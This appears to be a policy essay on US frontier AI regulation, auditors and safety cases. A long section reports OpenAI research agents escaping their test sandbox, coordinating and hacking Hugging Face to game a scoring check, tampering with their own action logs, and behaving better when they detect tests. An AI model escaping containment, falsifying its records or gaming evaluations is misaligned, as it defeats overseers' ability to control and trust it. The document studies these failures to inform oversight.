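| Takes effect | January 2026 | State agencies are preparing it | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 |
| Main purpose | Makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Sets up a system of independent organisations to assess models | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with annual outside audits |
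| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | None | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | State officials | Independent organisations | State officials | An outside auditor, who reports to the state |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make a similar case for SB 53. Legislating early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use in writing later laws. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, as long as companies have to report the events that matter.

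SB 53's reporting rules are weak because they leave out most near misses, from which the aviation industry learned a great deal. Companies need to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, its developer may not have to tell the state.

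Companies also write their own safety frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking skills for three days, an Illinois auditor can confirm that it did, but the law does not require the auditor to assess whether three days is enough. That is still an improvement on New York City's hiring law, under which the employer decides privately whether it needs an audit. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests that they did not expect it to burden them much.

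The computation threshold will need attention too. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The revenue limit reduces the burden of a broad definition, because many of those 200 models will belong to smaller companies, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model from the strictest rules.

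### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, suggests a different answer to the shortage of government experts. Governments would license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could devise its own rules and tests. The government would check the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that did not achieve them.

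Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government agency can and would have a reason to look for cheaper and better tests. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Commercial ethics boards compete for clients in medical research, and Boeing employed the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. To prevent such leniency, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's power to withdraw a regulator's licence.

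That power works well for common accidents, such as collisions between self-driving cars, but badly for rare disasters. If a lenient regulator supervises three developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, there is a 74% chance that no disaster happens in five years and the regulator's record looks perfect. The government would have to judge regulators by the quality of their work, so it would still need its own experts.

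California's SB 813 creates a system of this kind, and Hadfield was one of four experts who advised the state on next steps. Their recommendations, published in November 2026, address the problem of leniency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the auditors, could revoke a licence for a lack of independence or expertise, and would consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Assignment would remove much of that pressure, since an auditor could no longer lose work by annoying a client.

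There may not be enough auditors to assign. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent market for auditing frontier models does not yet exist, so the government should audit them itself at first and gradually hand the work to private auditors, while keeping the authority to step in. This order seems safer, because a government that cannot yet test a model itself will find it hard to tell a good private tester from a bad one.

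### The position in December 2026

Federal policy remained voluntary. In September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* groups the accord with the administration's other voluntary safeguards.

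Another proposal would give the AI industry its own regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that can fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency. Its strength comes from a law that requires most American stockbroking firms to join. Without such a law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the body and carry on selling.

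Congress had several bipartisan bills before it, but none had become law. The most ambitious was probably the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes it, the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license private auditors. Unlike the Illinois auditors, they would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether it had followed them. The June draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, though one of Trahan's aides said a later version would.

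In return, the bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. That would be a fair exchange if the federal checks were strong and started promptly, but a poor one if the new auditors took three years to become competent. The Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats seem eager to investigate AI companies, although it is unclear what any legislation would look like. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

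California's proposals went further than any rules in force elsewhere in the country. Governor Gavin Newsom presented them on 18 November. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that required audits and a "kill switch". Under the new proposals, developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, submit to independent testing throughout a model's development and show that they can shut the model down. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

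The cap would be difficult to write, because a developer could have one engineer approve each step and claim that a human was involved. The experts also want companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give officials a quantity to limit. But developers would report it themselves, and they could argue about which work counts.

The shutdown power is better designed, and it deals with much of what went wrong in June. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw it once the danger had passed,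 and investigate afterwards. But a shutdown order could not stop a stolen copy of a model, or one that its developer had already published for anyone to download.

The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, Newsom's successor, had not yet taken office. In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, so a court may rule on liability for such damage before the legislature acts to prevent it.

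California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress could therefore spare companies much of the duplicate paperwork without banning state laws, if it passed a standard at least as strong as the states' own.

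## Can institutional review make AI systems aligned?

California's proposed shutdown power would let officials switch off a dangerous model, but they would first have to know which model was dangerous. Sceptics of institutional review doubt that any regulator or ethics board can know this where alignment is concerned. Their argument runs:

1. To certify that a product has some property, reviewers need a test that is good evidence of the property when the product passes.
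2. Nobody has such a test for alignment.
3. Reviewers depend on developers for access to models and for expertise.
4. Models change faster than reviewers can examine them.
5. So reviewers cannot certify that a model is aligned.

If reviewers need a good test for alignment and nobody has one, even a well-staffed regulator with full access could not certify a model as aligned. If somebody found a good test, reviewers' dependence on developers and the speed of change in AI would make it harder to use.

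### What a passed test is worth

Reviewers can sometimes evaluate a technology without running a test. The FAA approves an airliner partly by checking calculations about how its parts can fail, which is possible because engineers know what each part is for. Nobody can yet check a large AI model this way, because developers train it on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and researchers can interpret only fragments of the result. Reviewers must therefore rely mainly on how the model behaves, and a model can behave differently when it detects a test.

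In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often contained remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

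Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned model would pass the regulator's test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned to 95%. But if a misaligned model usually detects the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 52%. Repeating the test barely helps, because a model that detected it once will probably detect it again, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

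Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Even with the poor test, a model that fails has a 91% chance of being misaligned, because an aligned model would rarely fail. So a test that is far too weak to justify approving a model can still justify holding it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what models can do. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The result ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The gap is more than four doublings, or over a year of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2024. Capability should be easier to test than alignment, since testers can check whether a program written by a model works.

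Developers can improve their tests. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, and then turned those failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use, so the tests measured something that matters. But developers can turn a failure into a test only after someone has seen it. Current evidence supports the claim that no test can certify alignment, although tests can often expose misalignment.

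### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness, and the agent had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company wanted to see what its models could do, so it had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

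According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but stuck agents found they could leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied software. They used it to share ways to cheat and reach the internet. By 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face.

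The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the test's published description and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent days attacking another company to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the program did not include.

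Several checks could have prevented this:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | OpenAI had tested it, but agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about |
| Staff observation | In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
| Security response | Agents' activity crashed the shared server on 4 July; staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed |
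| Automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests |
| Safeguards for customers | OpenAI did not use them in these tests, and later found that they can make such attacks over 100 times rarer |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after an agent had left the first unauthorised message. The next day, OpenAI staff traced the attack on Hugging Face to their own agents. The two companies found the problem without help from a regulator.

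Many of the failures were ordinary. As at Boeing, some employees knew things that the decision-makers did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this attack.

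Even so, an inspector could have noticed that the monitors were off without a test for alignment. Someone with a checklist and the authority to halt the tests might have prevented the attack. This considerably weakens the sceptical argument as a case against review in general.

But better monitoring would not have made the agents aligned. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, and that such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their written reasoning but continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Identical copies of a model could therefore behave well or badly depending on what they happened to read, which is another reason to distrust a test of a few copies.

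### What outside investigators added

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

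METR also partly disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI named the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. A company that thinks its agents want answers will hide the answers better, but if the agents want to fool the scoring program, the company also has to protect the program and the records it reads.

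Those records were already unreliable. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions. In about 7% of the logs, METR found that an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments in which the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people. But a reviewer who relies on a model's records has to consider that the model may have altered them.

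The investigation also supports the claim that reviewers depend on developers:

- OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions. METR did not examine whether the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would help.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR reported that the undisclosed cuts did not affect its conclusions.
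- The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down after the attack.
- They had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It said this worry had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but not its substantive conclusions. Boeing's representatives faced stronger pressure of the same kind.

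OpenAI deserves some credit because, when the investigators complained about gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them far more. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less impressed and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, by law if necessary. The NTSB is a good comparison because investigators depend on developers mostly as a result of current law, which legislators could change much more easily than anyone could invent a test for alignment. Expertise is harder to legislate for, because the people who understand these models best mostly work for the companies that make them.

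### Do models change too fast?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Investigators work faster than political institutions, but still slowly by the industry's standards. METR's report appeared 44 days after the last day it covered, and OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, eight days later. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

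But developers can also wait. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and restarted that run on 28 August. Models get ahead of reviewers only as long as nobody makes developers wait for the review. A rule could make them wait, though the delay would hurt the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the model.

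Reviewers can also save time by approving a developer's procedure for making changes, as the FDA does for some medical software. Some checks can run continuously. OpenAI's new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and it adds an estimated 20% to the computing required for the activity it monitors. A regulator could require such a system without understanding every model the system monitors.

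### Finding a method, verifying alignment and stopping a model

The sceptical argument is about certifying alignment. Review might also help people discover how to align AI systems, or stop systems that nobody has verified, and the evidence for these possibilities is quite different.

Reviewers are unlikely to discover a method for aligning AI systems, but they can change how companies use their money and staff. During its August pause, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and a regulator that withheld permission to train could push companies to do the same. The road test for diesel cars worked partly because carmakers already had technology that met the limits. AI developers have no equivalent for alignment, so a rule can only give them a reason to look for one. They may also look for whatever satisfies the reviewer, which might not make their systems aligned.

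No one inside or outside AI companies can currently verify that a system is aligned. Regulation might give researchers more time to work on the problem, but reviewers can do little beyond that.

Officials can stop a model as long as they know it exists and have the legal power to act. The US government got two models switched off in June 2026 without publishing its evidence. A regulator could also put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. Requiring proof of alignment would amount to a ban because no frontier model would pass, while nearly every model might pass the usual tests. It would be more practical to require evidence that a model will do little damage even if it turns out to be misaligned.

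### How a safety case works

Developers can present that evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for weak points.

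Suppose a company wants to train a model for a month on hacking tasks. Its main claim is that the model will not damage anyone else's computers during that month. It supports this with three smaller claims:

- The model is very unlikely to escape from its test environment. Earlier versions spent weeks trying to get out, and the company puts the chance of an escape at 1%.
- Monitors will notice an escape. In a trial with 200 staged escapes, they caught 196, so they miss 2%.
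- Staff will stop the run in time. In unannounced drills, they did so 95% of the time.

An escape does damage only if the monitors miss it or the staff respond too late. The chance of that is 2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%, or 6.9%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of an escape gives 0.069%, or about 1 in 1,450.

A good reviewer would ask whether these failures are independent. A model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to disable the monitors. This objection is realistic, because the July agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. If the monitors miss half of real escapes, the chance of damage rises to about 1 in 190. The reviewer could refuse permission until the company puts the monitors on separate computers that the model can't reach.

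Nothing in the example requires the model to be aligned, which is the best answer to the sceptics. But the argument works only while the company can contain the model, and containment is harder when customers want agents that can use the internet, their email and their files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access. Safety cases are therefore most convincing for training. They are much less convincing for a general assistant with a million users, because the developer has to rely on claims about alignment that nobody can verify.

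OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

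The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what the guidelines contain. Developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and attack their own test environments to find holes. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. That last requirement directly addresses the weakness of alignment tests, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

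*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, the run should pause automatically.

These are sensible rules, and several address what went wrong in July. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it went to customers. But the managers with the vetoes work for OpenAI. An internal advisory group may review their decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may oversee them. The check would be much stronger if an outsider could reject the safety case.

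OpenAI may be willing to accept something of the kind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. The company has also argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such definitions would help a great deal, because a regulator can't fairly reject a safety case if nobody has agreed what a good one contains.

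### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed, among other things, embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to check whether developers were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

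An embedded evaluator could see much more than a tester who receives a finished model. Someone with regular access to OpenAI's training runs might have heard about the message board in May, or noticed in July that the monitors were off. The evaluator could also learn how a developer's tests had changed, and whether managers had lowered a pass mark after a bad result. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work inside some of the firms and plants they oversee.

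There is little public evidence so far that either company has carried out its pledge. The best comparable example is METR's six days at OpenAI, but they took place a month before the pledges, concerned a single incident and ended when the work was done. Anthropic's decision to skip British testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a first for a major model according to Mondaq, weakens the case for voluntary checks.

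Embedded evaluators who work alongside developers may come to share the developers' views, and a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. The pledges would be worth much more if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval, and if someone other than the company chose and paid them. A law could require all of this, which would give officials a source of information that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

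### Delay, a halt, resilience or paced progress

Some people who think advanced AI could kill everyone want a regulator mainly because it would be slow. They accept much of the criticism of drug regulation, including the claim that excessive caution leads to deaths, but think the same caution is right for AI. In their view, if researchers need another ten years to solve alignment, a regulator that delays powerful AI by ten years has succeeded, even if its paperwork is useless.

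Critics reply that the delay might affect the wrong people. A large developer can afford lawyers, while a small group of safety researchers may have to stop work. Large companies might also capture the regulator and use it against smaller rivals. Supporters answer that even a captured or clumsy agency would slow the industry somewhat, and that without an agency nothing would.

Approval regulation can probably slow an industry. After 1962, the United States fell well behind Britain in introducing new drugs. But companies elsewhere carry on, as the same comparison shows. And a regulator that controlled only sales would not have delayed the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. Regulation intended to delay AI development would have to cover training in several countries at once, and would help only if researchers used the time well.

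Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that only a halt is enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose, and that a system much more capable than people could prevent them from correcting a mistake, leaving no chance to recover from the first serious failure. They want an international ban on developing such systems, and suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision.

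Inspectors could verify a halt by counting chips, whereas licensing would require them to measure alignment, which they can't do. But a halt would require the United States and China to agree to stop, and neither government has shown any interest in that.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on whether failures will come in small, survivable steps. Aviation became safe because investigators learned from crashes that left the rest of the world intact. The Hugging Face attack was also survivable, and OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot", learned from it. One of the outside investigators agreed in a post on Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get". Nobody knows whether later failures will be as easy to survive, so the attack is only limited reassurance.

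Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that safety depends mainly on the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that society should build resilience through better cyber defences, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether a shop or a fraudster will send it, so testing the model alone can't establish whether it is safe. On this view, the failure to certify alignment matters much less than sceptics suppose.

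The July attack gives them some support. OpenAI's ordinary customer safeguards made such attacks far rarer, so the surrounding system evidently mattered a great deal. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion and cut it off. But the agents attacked from inside a laboratory, before anyone had deployed the research model, and they found flaws at Hugging Face that its engineers had missed. Resilience is worth building whether or not alignment is possible, but rules that start at deployment would have come too late for this attack.

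The leading developers prefer to continue at a controlled pace. Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate on how fast they advance, with international cooperation later. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, because the rules might keep smaller competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, but a company that slows down alone does risk losing its lead. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the pace instead of the companies.

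By December the developers' proposals had become more specific. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that Amodei had presented ideas for legislation. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system that became too capable for them to understand. In their view, therefore, verifying alignment would not be enough.

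They left open who would enforce the limits. They suggested perplexity as the main measure, together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a developer can calculate it cheaply and often. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.
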